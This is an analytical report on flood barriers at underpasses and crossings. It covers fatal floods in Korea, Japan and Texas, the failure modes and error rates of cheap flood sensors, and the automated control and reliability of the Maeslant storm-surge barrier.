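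With the totals from the first table, an automatic barrier closes when the water is 23 cm deep. A remote barrier that needs approval closes at 44 cm, when cars can already float, and the crew finishes when the water is more than a metre deep. But if the land draining into the underpass covers only five times its floor area, as it may at another underpass a few streets away, the water takes 28 minutes to rise from 15 cm to 34 cm, so an officer has time to approve the closure.

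After the Busan deaths, the interior ministry promised barriers at 145 underpasses, as Jo reported in *'Automatic Barrier Systems' Installed at 145 Flood-Prone Underground Roads Nationwide*. Heavy rain can flood many underpasses at once, so staff would be able to close the barriers remotely. Three years later, the Osong underpass did not have one.

### Chiba, August 2026

On the evening of 13 August 2026, record rain flooded Chiba Prefecture. By 20 August the Cabinet Office had counted 13 people dead and one missing. It confirmed casualties at an underpass on National Route 16 in Chiba City but did not say how many. News On Japan's *Floodwaters Strand 1,200 Cars in Chiba* reported that a man in his 40s died after his vehicle went under water at an underpass in the same ward as the Route 16 casualties, where a drainage pump and its backup generator had failed.

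The official investigation so far is the Kanto Regional Development Bureau's interim report of 21 August, *Murata-cho Underpass Drainage Equipment Investigation* (2026). Heavy rain began at about 16:00 and brought 178 mm in four and a half hours, including 58 mm in the hour to 18:30. Road cameras showed the pumps were keeping the underpass clear. At 20:30 the power failed, the pumps stopped and the emergency generator did not start. Somebody started it by hand at about 00:16, 226 minutes later.

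Staff could not rely on their screens during that time. A gauge in the drainage pit sends water levels to the Chiba National Highway Office over the mobile phone network, but the office's monitor did not display the level properly from the power cut until the generator started. Even after the power came back, the readings did not match the real water level.

The generator dates from 1984 and starts only if a sensor detects a power cut and the water gauge signals that the level is too high. Most emergency generators need only the power-cut signal. The underpass has two water gauges of different types, but if one fails, staff have to switch to the other by hand. A wrong level reading could therefore have kept the generator off. The investigators think the strange readings and the long downpour may have been related to the failure, but they have not established the cause. When they cut the power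 again and poured water into the pit, the generator and pumps worked. Inspections between May and July had also found nothing wrong.

The interim report does not give the time when the water became too deep to drive through or when anyone closed the road, so it is impossible to work out the lead time. It is possible to test the rule that the bureau adopted afterwards. According to Kanto Regional Development Bureau's *Murata-cho Underpass Will Close at a Level 4 Heavy Rain Warning* (2026), the road now closes in any of three cases:

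- the weather service issues a Level 4 heavy rain warning, the second highest of five levels
- rainfall reaches 50 mm in an hour, measured or forecast
- the road manager or the police judge that the underpass may flood

On 13 August the second condition would have closed the road by 18:30, two hours before the power cut. The bureau wrote the rule after the flood, so it should fit that day's events. The closure would have looked unnecessary at first, because the pumps kept the underpass clear until 20:30, but it would not have depended on the pumps, the generator or the gauge in the pit.

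The bureau soon had a chance to use the rule. On 6 September, its *Possible Road Closure Due to Heavy Rain* (2026) warned drivers that a typhoon might close the underpass. A Level 4 warning followed, and the road closed. With that much notice, a person could decide whether to close the road without putting drivers at risk.

On 7 September, as the closure at Murata-cho was ending, heavy rain flooded a city underpass in Iwaki, Fukushima Prefecture, and a woman in her 60s died in her vehicle. A panel of experts and officials found that the pumps had worked as designed but could not keep up with rain of more than 30 mm an hour, according to Iwaki Minpo's *Rainfall Beyond Pump Capacity Confirmed as Cause of Kashima Flooding* (2026). People had first suspected that a swollen river nearby had stopped the underpass from draining. Because the pumps had not failed, a system that closes the road only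 when a pump breaks would have missed this flood.

Iwaki now closes underpasses in advance too, at 30 mm of rain an hour or a Level 3 warning. The lower limits make sense because rain of little more than 30 mm an hour flooded the road, and eight of the city's 24 underpasses have no pumps. But staff still put out the barricades by hand, according to Iwaki Minpo's *Kashima Underpass to Reopen on the 17th* (2026), so a sudden storm could flood the road before they arrive. The expert panel will consider automatic barriers.

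Japan's transport ministry has since chosen to address the travel time first. On 6 October it published guidelines that call for remote-controlled barriers at the most dangerous of the country's 3,841 underpasses, according to Jiji Press's *Remote Barriers for High-Risk Underpasses* (2026). Managers are to close those roads in advance when a Level 4 warning comes or rainfall reaches a set amount. The guidelines leave a person in charge of the barrier, which is reasonable when the warning comes hours ahead but less helpful in the sudden local downpours that the Chubu review described.

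### When the journey is the danger

Sometimes staff cannot reach the site. At 2:23 on 11 August 2025, debris jammed a pump at the Yamanoshita pumping station in Kumamoto, southern Japan, and a circuit breaker cut the power. Staff did not go to check the station because the surrounding streets had flooded. The city's review committee decided that they had acted correctly, according to Kumamoto City's *Report on Pumping Stations in the August 2025 Heavy Rain* (2026). The water in the district reached about 127 cm, but the committee estimated that it rose only a few centimetres after the pump stopped. The delay therefore did little harm, although no one could have known that when the pump stopped.

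People who close gates by hand face a worse version of this problem. Japan has thousands of land gates, which close openings in river embankments and sea walls. People walk or drive through the openings in normal weather, and when a flood or tsunami is coming, someone has to go and shut the gate. Many operators of coastal gates died in the 2011 tsunami, according to Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Improvement Measures Following the Survey of River Land Gates* (2026). An operator's time budget needs one more item:

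- time to spare = lead time − (notify + travel + close + escape)

If a tsunami arrives 30 minutes after the warning and the operator needs five minutes to get the message, ten to reach the gate, ten to shut it and ten to reach high ground, the gate will be shut in time, but the operator will still be five minutes from high ground when the tsunami arrives.

After the tsunami, the transport ministry added safety measures for operators to its guidelines for coastal gates. Under the rules for river gates, operators must leave when the work becomes unsafe and must not operate a gate on site if a tsunami may come over it. By August 2025, such rules covered every nationally managed river gate that needs someone on site, and 1,480 of the 1,834 such gates under prefectures and large cities. The internal affairs ministry also found that some operators expected to go out during a tsunami warning because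 nobody had told them that the river manager did not want them to.

In 2023 the transport ministry told river managers to consider operating gates remotely or automatically. Many chose a simpler option, and by August 2025 prefectures and large cities kept 775 of their 2,903 river gates shut all the time and had merged or removed another 107. A gate that is always shut needs no sensor or operator, but people who once used the opening take another route every day.

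Leaving people to close gates without clear instructions can also lead to flooding. In the heavy rain of July 2018, operators in Okayama Prefecture could not close some gates, and flooding followed. Officials who reviewed the flooding concluded that residents and authorities had to agree on who closes each gate and when, and then practise. Of the 93 river gates with written rules that the internal affairs ministry examined, 11 had rules that gave no criterion for closing and left the timing to the operator's judgement.

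### What a reviewer can catch

None of the accounts of these floods describes a person who stopped a closure because of a false reading, or who kept a barrier raised because a car was underneath. Such cases may still happen without being reported. Officials investigate deaths, but an officer who checks a camera, sees a dry road and dismisses an alarm may leave only a log entry.

Measurements of how well control rooms perform are just as hard to find. The fire authorities in Busan missed two calls, but we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many they answered. A control room could measure its performance by recording when each alarm arrives, when somebody opens it, when that person decides and when the barrier closes.

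There is better evidence that people do jobs a water-level sensor cannot. When a gate closes across a road, somebody has to stop the traffic and direct residents who are still leaving. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications examined 27 such gates and found that 15 had no written procedure for controlling traffic. One river manager with detailed written steps said they had helped control traffic smoothly in a real disaster. An automatic gate that closed too early could trap the people it was meant to protect if it blocked an evacuation route, so the case for keeping a person involved is stronger on those routes than on a road with an easy detour.

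People can also recover from failures that the equipment cannot. At Murata-cho, a person started the generator after the automatic system failed to start it. This took almost four hours, perhaps partly because the office had no reliable water level reading. The investigators recommended cameras, remote monitoring of the generator and regular practice in starting it by hand.

Human instructions can be wrong too. In September 2022, a stream in Pohang, South Korea, overflowed during a typhoon, and seven residents of an apartment building died in its underground car park. They had gone down to move their cars after the management office made an announcement, according to Asia Economy.

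At Osong, the villager by the river could see how weak the levee was about 100 minutes before it failed, which a sensor in the underpass could not have detected. That is a good reason to let people close a road early, but it doesn't justify making a barrier wait for approval once the water has reached its trigger level. The same barrier can close automatically at that level and still let people close it sooner. The third condition at Murata-cho already lets road managers and police close the underpass on their own judgement, whatever the rain gauges show.

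Reopening a road leaves more time for human review than closing it does. On 7 September the weather service lowered its warning to Level 3, and the road managers checked the underpass before reopening it at 10:30, according to the Kanto Regional Development Bureau's *Heavy Rain Road Closure Lifted* (2026).

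## How often are cheap flood sensors wrong, and in what ways?

Closing a road without human review saves minutes, but one bad reading can then lower a barrier on a dry road or leave it up during a flood. Published figures on cheap flood sensors mostly cover accuracy, damage and missing data. Figures on how often a sensor would have closed a road unnecessarily are much harder to find.

### How the sensors work and fail

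The float switch is the simplest type. In KVUE's *Here's why the crossing arms didn't work*, Scott Prinsen, a project manager with Austin's Flood Warning System, compared it to the float in a toilet. Rising water lifts a lever, which triggers the warning equipment at a set height. The switch can only be on or off, so if mud jams the lever in the low position, staff see the same signal as they would for a dry creek bed.

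Bexar County uses pressure transducers, which can sit below road level and detect a flood before it reaches the surface. The US Geological Survey (USGS) chose the same type for Madison, Wisconsin, and installed the sensors inside storm sewer inlets, according to its *Low-Cost Sensor Networks for Pluvial Flash Flood Detection and Early Warning*. *A Review of Cutting-Edge Sensor Technologies for Improved Flood Monitoring* describes pressure sensors as economical, but they can underestimate water depth if dirt blocks the tube that corrects for air pressure. If air pressure then falls by 1.5 kilopascals as a storm arrives, the reading is 15 cm too low.

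Cheap depth sensors can also drift, meaning their readings slowly move away from the true depth. In tests for *A Low-Cost Water Depth and Electrical Conductivity Sensor*, recalibration corrected the drift, and even without it the device could track rises and falls in the water. But closing a barrier at the right time requires the actual depth. A barrier set to close at 15 cm will close at 10 cm if the reading has drifted up by 5 cm, and at 20 cm if it has drifted down by the same amount.

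An ultrasonic sensor hangs above the road, out of reach of most debris, but its accuracy depends on the air between it and the water. Sound travels about 1.8 percent faster at 30°C than at 20°C, so a sensor 3 m above the street that assumes one of these temperatures when the air is at the other is off by about 5 cm. According to USGS, condensation, fog and splashes from passing vehicles can also distort the readings, and insects or debris can get in the way.

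Radar gauges also time an echo, but their radio waves are unaffected by air temperature and condensation, according to *Wavelet-Guided Water-Level Estimation for ISAC* (2025). The same paper puts the cost of a radar or pressure sensor with its solar supply and modem at more than $2,000. *Cost-Effective Radar Sensors for Field-Based Water Level Monitoring with Sub-Centimeter Accuracy* (2026) describes field tests of three radar sensors, all of which found the water surface to within a few centimetres in two runs of several minutes each. The most complex sensor did so only after the researchers narrowed the zone in which it searched for an echo.

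| Sensor | Common faults | Likely result at a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Float switch | Debris jams or breaks the lever | Missed closure |
| Pressure transducer | Drift, silt, a blocked air tube | Closure at the wrong depth |
| Ultrasonic | Heat, fog, splashes, insects, parked cars | False closure, or a late one in hot sun |
| Radar | Parked cars, floating debris, stray echoes | False closure |
| Any type | Flat battery, lost signal | Missed closure, if the barrier waits for a high reading |

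Many of the complaints about each type of sensor come from people who prefer another type. USGS lists the faults of ultrasonic sensors to explain why it chose pressure sensors. Eos' *Alerting Communities to Hyperlocalized Urban Flooding*, an article about FloodNet's ultrasonic design, says pressure sensors in sewers are prone to damage and need frequent maintenance. *Development of High-Precision Urban Flood-Monitoring Technology for Sustainable Smart Cities* proposes an alternative to South Korea's road sensors, which have to touch the water, and says rubbish and floating objects are likely to cause errors in the existing sensors. All three criticisms are plausible, but none includes a failure rate.

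Henaff, Mydlarz and colleagues (2021), in *Street-Level Flooding Platform*, compared an ultrasonic sensor with a strip whose electrical resistance changes as water covers it. They left both over still water for about three days, and the strip's readings drifted more. When they pumped water in and out of a tank, the strip also underestimated some depths and could not detect water less than about an inch deep. They chose the ultrasonic sensor, which became the basis of FloodNet.

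### Accurate sensors that stop working

The US Department of Homeland Security and the storm water utility for Charlotte, North Carolina, tested 118 low-cost sensors in a trial whose monitoring phase ended in February 2020. The Water Environment Federation reports that every sensor met the accuracy standards. Route Fifty's *DIY guide to installing low-cost flood sensors* (2020) quotes the department's guidebook, which gives the accuracy as 0.10 feet (3 cm). USGS gauges are more accurate, but a 3 cm error would not make 5 cm of water read as 15 cm.

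Keeping the sensors running was harder. Falling trees, debris in the stream and vandals damaged about 20 percent of the sensors, or around 24. Insects damaged units that lacked a full enclosure. The sensors ran on solar power and were seriously disrupted when cloudy weather lasted three days or more, as it can before a flood. Accuracy tests miss these failures because a sensor with a flat battery gives no reading to check.

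The department changed the design after the trial, so later models may do better. In June 2026 Mecklenburg County's system had 65 low-cost sensors and 50 USGS gauges, according to the county's *Mecklenburg Co Flood Info & Notification Sys (FINS)* (2026). The county calls its three alarm levels Alert, Investigate and Emergency, which suggests that staff check at least some high readings before treating them as an emergency.

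### What 96.6 percent availability means in Taiwan

Taiwan had 2,072 flood sensors on its roads in June 2024, with an overall availability of 96.6 percent, according to a report by the Control Yuan (2025), the branch of government that investigates public bodies. The Water Resources Agency, which subsidises the sensors, expects each one to send at least 24 readings a day but counts a day's data as usable if 21 arrive, to allow for poor connections.

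A sensor could therefore go silent for three hours every day and still score 100 percent. A broken sensor that reported zero every hour could also score 100 percent. Prinsen told KVUE that some Austin crossings go from dry to flooded in 10 to 15 minutes. At those crossings, the whole rise could happen during a permitted gap.

Availability is also an average over all kinds of weather. At 96.6 percent, an average sensor is unusable about 12 days a year. If six of those days were among the year's ten stormiest, its availability would still be 96.6 percent. A county that wants to automate a barrier needs to know how likely the sensor is to fail during a flood, and the yearly average can understate that risk.

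Taiwan's auditors found that 69.69 percent of the sensors had recorded no flooding between 2016 and 2022. The Control Yuan found that "no flooding" meant no reading above 10 cm, the depth at which the agency starts to track an incident. It then asked local governments what their sensors had recorded during Typhoon Gaemi in July 2024.

| Depth recorded during Typhoon Gaemi | Share |
|---|---|
| No water | 50.38% |
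| 0 to 1 cm | 9.67% |
| 1 to 5 cm | 8.25% |
| 5 to 10 cm | 5.96% |
| 10 cm or more | 25.74% |

By the auditors' standard, about 74 percent of the sensors recorded no flood in the typhoon, but nearly a third of the sensors that recorded no flood had detected some water. The shallowest readings could be noise. A working sensor may also never record a flood because none has reached it. The agency began subsidising road sensors only in 2019, so most had probably been in place for less than four years. Taichung's city government said drainage works had greatly reduced flooding, and it compared its sensors to burglar alarms, which are not useless just because no burglar has come.

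None of this proves that the sensors reporting no water work, because a reading of zero can come from a dry street or a broken sensor. Someone has to check the site to find out which. The agency compares readings with conditions on the ground during typhoons and heavy rain. Some sensors have cameras for remote checks, but Yunlin County complained that the pictures are often blurry at night or in heavy rain. Blurry pictures would also weaken human review of a closure, because the officer would have little evidence except the reading that set off the alarm.

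Local governments also worry about upkeep. The first sensors in Taoyuan have run for more than five years, and the city wants central funding for maintenance, communications and power. Hsinchu County said there was no common technical standard, so usually only the original supplier could repair a sensor. If the supplier couldn't or wouldn't repair it after the warranty ended, the county had to buy a new one. Yilan County would rather rent sensors, because the subsidy covers equipment but not maintenance.

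### Telling a flood from a parked car

New York's FloodNet had 400 sensors by July 2026 and had recorded more than 2,400 floods since October 2020, according to NYU Tandon's *FloodNet NYC Reaches 400 Sensors, Providing Citywide View of Street-Level Flooding* (2026). Before a reading counts as a flood, FloodNet has to rule out several other causes. FloodNet's *FloodSense street sign mounted flood depth sensor* (2022) describes the process:

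1. Find the distance to the dry street from the middle value of the night's readings, because sunlight disturbs readings during the day.
2. Discard depths below 10 mm, and depths too great to be water, such as the five or six feet that appear when a person stands under the sensor.
3. Remove isolated blips, chains of pulses, and the flat line that rubbish or a parked car produces.

Heat in the sensor's housing makes the street appear lower than it is during the day. The sensor then underestimates the depth of water on the street, which would delay a closure. This error is less likely during rain because clouds usually block the sun, but New York also has tidal floods, which can happen on clear days.

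Filters like these can discard readings from a real flood. In May 2026 FloodNet measured nearly four feet of water in Hollis, Queens, about a foot less than the depth the filter attributes to a person. A sudden flood is even harder to distinguish from an obstacle. In the Osong calculation, the water rose 2.5 cm a second, so two readings a minute apart would differ by 150 cm, about the height of a car. A filter that rejected every jump of that size would keep the barrier open as the underpass filled.

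A team member checks every flood in FloodNet's published list, according to FloodNet's description of the data, so we can't use the 2,400 floods to measure how well the software would perform alone. In a presentation to city officials and researchers, Mydlarz and colleagues gave false flood alerts as a reason to clean the data. They were still developing machine-learning models to separate floods from noise and working out which errors to filter in real time and which to clean up later. An automatic barrier would have to rely on the real-time filters.

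In early tests on a rooftop, Henaff and colleagues lost fewer than 0.01 percent of data packets, or fewer than about 53 a year at one reading a minute. On the streets, the team had trouble with poor connections and failures of its gateways, the radio stations that pass on readings from many sensors. It began moving to sensors with their own mobile connections.

### When the flood breaks the sensor

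According to Prinsen, a month's worth of rain fell on the Austin area in two hours on 3 May 2019. The flood carried a shopping cart, a boulder and large tree trunks down Williamson Creek to the crossing at Old Bee Caves Road. The debris badly damaged the float switch, which sat a few inches above the creek, and the barrier arms stayed up. Three young women drove onto the crossing and got stuck in the rising water. Police pulled them and their dog out with a rope.

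Prinsen said the damage kept the arms from coming down as quickly as the city wanted. But police told KVUE that firefighters had lowered the arms by hand after the rescue, so the automatic system may never have closed the road. On 15 May, police said the cause was still unclear, according to Community Impact. Prinsen's explanation is plausible, since city crews had to repair the equipment and clear debris the next morning.

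A flood gauge registered just over 11 feet of water that night, the second-highest level on record for Williamson Creek. The city was measuring the flood while the arms were up. If the arms had responded to either instrument, they might have closed in time.

In Hays County, just south-west of Austin, two record floods within five months in 2015 washed away USGS gauges. The county's own monitoring system for low-water crossings also failed to give emergency managers the information they needed, according to *Increasing the Safety of Hays County Citizens and First Responders*, a county report for the Texas Water Development Board. USGS gauges cost many times as much as cheap sensors, so a higher price doesn't guarantee that an instrument will survive. In both Hays County and Austin, the equipment failed in the kind of flood it was meant to detect, so a failure rate measured in ordinary weather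 would have made it look safer than it was.

Hays County then installed new sensors at 22 of its more than 200 low-water crossings and compared ways to send the data:

- Mobile networks can slow down or jam in an emergency.
- The government's weather satellites can take up to an hour to pass on data and cannot carry commands back to the site.
- A private satellite service is fast but expensive for large amounts of data.
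- A dedicated radio network costs a lot at the start, but staff can control it themselves and send commands over it.

The county chose radio. A weather satellite with an hour's delay would be too slow to close a road that floods in 15 minutes. An edge sensor wired to its barrier could close the road without any of these links, but staff would still need a link to find out that the road had closed.

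The county also bought gates, but staff have to close them by hand. It rejected automatic gates because of safety concerns, maintenance costs, liability and the risk that a malfunction would cause "indiscriminate" road closures. According to FEMA, the county's warning lights do come on automatically. The county had seen its equipment miss floods and still decided that a person should close the gates. Manual gates avoid false closures from faulty equipment, but a crew must reach each one in time.

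A working instrument can also give misleading readings if it is badly placed. When Hurricane Harvey struck partway through the project, strong wind against the county's tallest dam carried the rain right over a gauge. The gauge recorded too little rain, and the county decided to move it.

### The road beside Beitel Creek

On 12 June 2025, floods killed 13 people in San Antonio, 11 of them in the Beitel Creek area. The water swept about 15 vehicles off the westbound access road of Loop 410, a highway around the city. Low-water crossings upstream and downstream had detection systems that could switch on warning lights, but the access road had no such system, according to KSAT's *Why Loop 410 access road in floodplain lacks warning system* (2025).

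The San Antonio River Authority's analysis explains why nobody had treated this road as a crossing. The bridge over the creek stayed above the water, but the flood covered the stretch before the bridge, where the road runs alongside the creek. A sensor under the bridge deck could have correctly reported that the bridge was clear while cars were floating away a short distance up the road.

The flood was not especially rare at that point on the creek. The authority estimated that a flow as large as the one at the access road occurs once every 10 to 25 years on average, which means a 34 to 65 percent chance of at least one in a decade. The rain was rarer in part of the area upstream, where more than 7.1 inches fell in three hours, enough for a storm with a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. Draft flood maps also showed more than 400 yards of the road within the floodplain.

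Even the later analysis may have underestimated the water. The authority's model put the maximum depth at 2.3 feet, at about 6 a.m., but a KSAT camera had filmed someone wading through chest-deep water at about 5:20 a.m. The model left out drainage from streets and construction areas, which could explain the difference. The authority recommended that owners of roads beside floodplains assess the risk and consider high-water detection.

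Auditors in Taiwan found the same gap in 2,198 villages and urban neighbourhoods, which had reported flooding between 2016 and 2022 but had no sensor. The Water Resources Agency said that most had flooded only once, perhaps because leaves or rubbish had blocked a drain. But 978 had flooded at least twice, and 40 at least seven times. Cheap sensors are most clearly useful in such places, because even a fault-prone one can give a warning that people there do not get now.

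### Why most closures could be false

Even a tiny error rate adds up when a sensor takes readings all year. Take one that reads every five minutes, as those in Madison do, and assume that one reading in 10,000 is falsely high. The crossing has four real floods a year, and the barrier closes for each of them:

- readings a year = 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120
- false closures a year = 105,120 / 10,000 = about 10.5
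- share of closures that are justified = 4 / (4 + 10.5) = 28 percent

A sensor can therefore be right 99.99 percent of the time even though nearly three out of four of the road closures it triggers are wrong. This error rate is assumed, but the same calculation works with a measured one.

Requiring three high readings in a row removes nearly all the false closures if the errors are independent. The chance that any three given readings are all false is then one in a trillion, so the barrier would close wrongly about once in ten million years. Real errors aren't independent, since a parked car can stay under the sensor for an hour and affect 12 readings. If one in ten false alarms comes from something that lasts at least ten minutes, the barrier still closes wrongly about once a year, and 79 percent of its closures are justified, compared with 28 percent without the three-reading rule.

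Waiting for three readings in a row means the barrier starts to close 10 to 15 minutes after the water reaches the trigger level. Some Austin crossings go from dry to flooded in that time. The first reading may come up to five minutes after the water reaches that level, and the third comes ten minutes after the first. If splashing or a poor connection spoils one reading in ten during a flood, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one of the first three is missing or wrong. The count then has to start again, which delays the closure further.

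Taking a reading every minute would cut the ten-minute wait to two minutes. To save battery, the device could measure more often only when it detects water, and the prototype that Henaff and colleagues built already sent data faster during a flood. But a sensor that takes readings a few seconds apart could measure the splash from the same bus each time, and repeating the readings won't help it distinguish a parked car from water.

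False closures are a bigger problem at crossings that rarely flood. At a crossing with one flood in ten years, the sensor that closes on a single reading would be right in about 1 percent of its closures. Requiring three readings would raise that to only 9 percent. Yet Balke and colleagues recommend automatic warnings partly for roads that seldom flood, because local people forget the danger there. Drivers may therefore have the most reason to distrust automatic warnings on the roads where they most need them.

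A county can measure a sensor's error rate before connecting it to a barrier by recording each time it would have closed the road, while staff check whether there was water. A short trial at one site proves little, because even a sensor that averages six false closures a year has a 5 percent chance of producing none in six months. If 20 identical sensors at similar sites ran for six months without a false alarm, the county could be 95 percent confident that the average was below 0.3 false closures per sensor a year. The trial should include at least one serious storm, since dry weather would reveal false closures but not missed ones.

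## What happens when floodgates operate themselves?

The Maeslant barrier, between Rotterdam and the North Sea, protects about two million people from storm surges. A computer has controlled it since 1997 and closes it without human review. The barrier is expensive, with two floating gates that are each 210 metres long and 22 metres high, and a trained team stands by when they move. Engineers have also spent decades working out how often its automatic closing could fail, and road barriers have no comparable record.

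The reason for automating it also differs from that at a Texas creek. A storm surge gives people most of a day's notice, which is enough time to decide, but the designers left people out of the decision because they expected them to get it wrong too often.

### From forecast to closed gates

The software closes the Maeslant barrier when it predicts water more than 3.0 metres above NAP at Rotterdam or 2.9 metres at Dordrecht, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier. NAP is the Dutch reference level for heights, close to average sea level. The software recalculates the expected levels every ten minutes from readings at weather stations and buoys, according to CGI, the company that built it.

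One program decides whether to close a floodgate, and others carry out the decision. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes three such programs. BOS, short for the Dutch for "decision and support system", determines whether and when to close or open. BesW takes commands from BOS and runs the pumps, valves and dock doors. BesL drives the machine that pushes each gate into the river. A road barrier can be split the same way, with one program that compares the water level with the trigger level and another that runs the motor. If the first program fails, staff can still use the second to lower the arm.

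Timing is harder here than on a road, because closed gates also hold back the Rhine. When the river carries less than 6,000 cubic metres a second, the gates can close once the sea passes 2 metres above NAP, according to Waasdorp's 2025 Delft master's thesis, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact on the Maeslant barrier's Non-Closure Probability*. At higher flows, they close at the turn of the tide, while the water inside is low enough to leave room for the river.

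The barrier first closed automatically at its normal trigger level during storm Pia on 21 December 2023. The times come from *Stormvloedrapport SR101*, the official report on the storm (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 01:00 | BOS pages the operating team |
| About 03:00 | The team is in place, and BOS expects to close at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port gets a first warning |
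| 16:30 | The port gets a request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | Signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates float out |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rest on the river bed |
| 22:20 | The sea peaks at 3.13 m at Hook of Holland |
| About 04:00 | The gates are afloat again |

BOS paged the team 19 hours before the gates moved. On the scale of authority levels, it acted unless vetoed, and the team had those 19 hours to veto. Don de Bake, who led the closure, writes that the team had to supervise and to step in if BOS seemed about to make a wrong decision or stopped working, but neither happened.

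Nobody can measure afterwards whether such a closure was necessary. The water at Rotterdam reached only 2.44 metres, but Rijkswaterstaat had forecast 3.00 metres with the gates open. At Hook of Holland, on the seaward side, the peak was 3 cm above the forecast, which suggests that the Rotterdam forecast was about right. But the same storm's forecast for Delfzijl, in the north, was 58 cm too high. A county with a sensor at a low-water crossing can check a closure more easily, since someone can look at the road.

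The barrier so rarely needs to close that Rijkswaterstaat has added closures. For storm Eleanor, in January 2018, it lowered the closure trigger to 2.6 metres to test the barrier in rough weather, according to Dutch Water Sector, a trade news site. The barrier had closed in one earlier storm, in 2007. That closure must also have used a lower trigger, because Pia was the first storm to reach the normal level.

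### Was a person too unreliable?

CGI writes that a person makes a wrong decision once in 1,000 times, and that the ministry therefore thought it safer to let a computer decide. The figure mattered because the barrier was supposed to fail so rarely. The sea makes a closure necessary about once in ten years, as van den Brink and de Goederen (2017), in *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier*, estimate. The original requirement allowed one failure in 1,000 closures:

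- years between missed closures = 10 × 1,000 = 10,000

The allowance of one failure to close in 1,000 covers jammed doors and failed pumps as well as wrong decisions to stay open. A person who errs once in 1,000 times would use up all of it. The designers limited wrong decisions to stay open to one in 100,000, or 1 percent of the allowance.

One in 1,000 is a rough figure. CGI calls it scientifically proven but names no study. Waasdorp takes error rates from THERP, a method the nuclear industry uses. They range from 1 in 1,000 for a simple detection task by a highly trained operator to 6 in 10 for a complex diagnosis by an untrained one. One in 1,000 therefore seems too low for a single operator with a hard decision. But a team with 19 hours, fresh forecasts and colleagues to question its reasoning should make fewer mistakes than one officer with five minutes. Neither source measures how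 often such teams misjudge a storm surge.

CGI's figures for its own software are also hard to check. It claims a reliability above 99.995 percent per operation, which allows up to one failure in 20,000. The limit for wrongly deciding to stay open was stricter, at one in 100,000, but the two figures may cover different failures. CGI concedes that tests could not prove the required reliability because they would take at least 2,000 years.

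### A requirement ten times weaker

By 2006 the barrier no longer met its requirement of at most one failure in 1,000. De Deugd (2006), in *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering*, reports that an official assessment found it less than 99.9 percent reliable. The main report of the *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (2006) put the chance that the barrier would fail to close at no more than 1 in 100 for the coming storm season. That February, a member of parliament had asked whether engineers could still reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000 or would be stuck at 1 in 100, according to the Dutch lower house's *Regeling van werkzaamheden* (2006). The legal limit is now 1 in 100.

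| Period | What the figure describes | Chance of non-closure per request |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Requirement | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2006–2007 | Estimate for the storm season | At most 1 in 100 |
| 2025 | Legal limit | 1 in 100 |
| 2025 | Technical risk model, before it counts repairs by staff | 7 in 100 (or 70 in 100) |
| 2025 | Waasdorp's scenarios, from well-trained to badly trained staff | 0.4 to 9 in 100 |

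If the barrier failed to close 1 time in 100, it would miss a necessary closure about once in 1,000 years. Rijkswaterstaat studied whether closing at a lower water level could make up for the weaker performance, and its *Systeemanalyse Rijn-Maasmonding* describes calculations with a trigger of 2.8 metres at Rotterdam. A lower trigger would keep out more of the moderate surges, but it would also stop ships more often, and it can't help if the gates fail to move in a storm.

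Rising seas will increase the number of missed closures even if the machinery stays equally reliable. Van den Brink and de Goederen calculate that the barrier will need to close twice as often with every 18 cm of sea-level rise. After 36 cm, it would have to close every two and a half years, and with a failure rate of 1 in 100 it would miss a closure about once in 250 years.

The weaker requirement also undermines the original case for leaving people out. If the machinery fails once in 100 closures, a person who errs once in 1,000 raises the total chance of a missed closure only from 1.0 to 1.1 percent. Similarly, if the arm at a low-water crossing sticks in 5 percent of floods and the officer who reviews closures wrongly cancels 1 percent of them, the county should repair the arm first. The county may still want to remove the officer to save time, but that is a different argument from the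 Dutch one.

### People as the backup

Rijkswaterstaat estimates the chance of non-closure with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from "the barrier does not close" and works back through the faults that could cause it. Analysts then look at the smallest combinations of faults that would keep the barrier open, and add a repair by staff wherever one is possible. Waasdorp gives the result before these repairs as 0.07 in one passage and 0.7 in another. The smaller figure fits his later sums. To bring the result down to the legal limit, the repairs have to rescue a large share of failed closures:

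- starting from 0.07: 1 − 0.01/0.07 = 86 percent
- starting from 0.7: 1 − 0.01/0.7 = 99 percent

The designers thought people were too unreliable to decide whether to close the barrier, but it now depends on people to finish closing it when the machinery fails. The model's success rates come from the same nuclear method, and nobody has validated them against how the barrier's own staff perform. Waasdorp describes a case in which workers serviced a water pump but did not test it afterwards, and its fault was discovered only when the barrier needed the pump.

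Waasdorp calculated a 0.4 percent chance of non-closure with well-trained staff, 1 percent with ordinary training and 9 percent with poor training. The exact values mean little because they are based on general error rates, but the wide gap suggests that manual closure is a much less reliable backup if staff never practise it.

He also listed 58 causes of failure that the official analysis leaves out or treats badly, including ground movement, a pandemic that keeps staff at home, and the loss of knowledge when engineers retire. He asked nine experts how much these might add to the risk, and four answered. On average, they thought each cause would raise the chance of failure by a twentieth, from 1 percent to 1.05 percent. One expert thought the conditions of a severe storm could double it, because the barrier has never faced the kind of storm it was built for.

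Combining all the experts' events, Waasdorp gets a 31 to 34 percent chance of non-closure, which he tells readers not to take literally. They shouldn't, because his formula gives every event a full 1 percent chance of stopping the barrier, plus the small increase that the experts estimated. His results imply about 36 events:

- result if the experts had seen no extra risk at all = 1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30 percent
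- result if their increases are simply added = 1 percent × (1 + 36 × 0.05) = 2.8 percent

The second figure is more believable, although it comes from four people's guesses about events that partly overlap. It would still put the barrier at almost three times the legal limit.

A stronger criticism is that outsiders can't check the official model. Waasdorp quotes Rijkswaterstaat's own statutory assessment, which found that independent verification was impossible because the assumptions and data weren't transparent enough. One person maintains the fault tree, which has some branches more than 20 layers deep and still uses an outdated method for estimating software failures. It identifies the software for the dock doors as the weakest point, but that result may reflect the outdated method more than the doors themselves.

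### What a proof can cover

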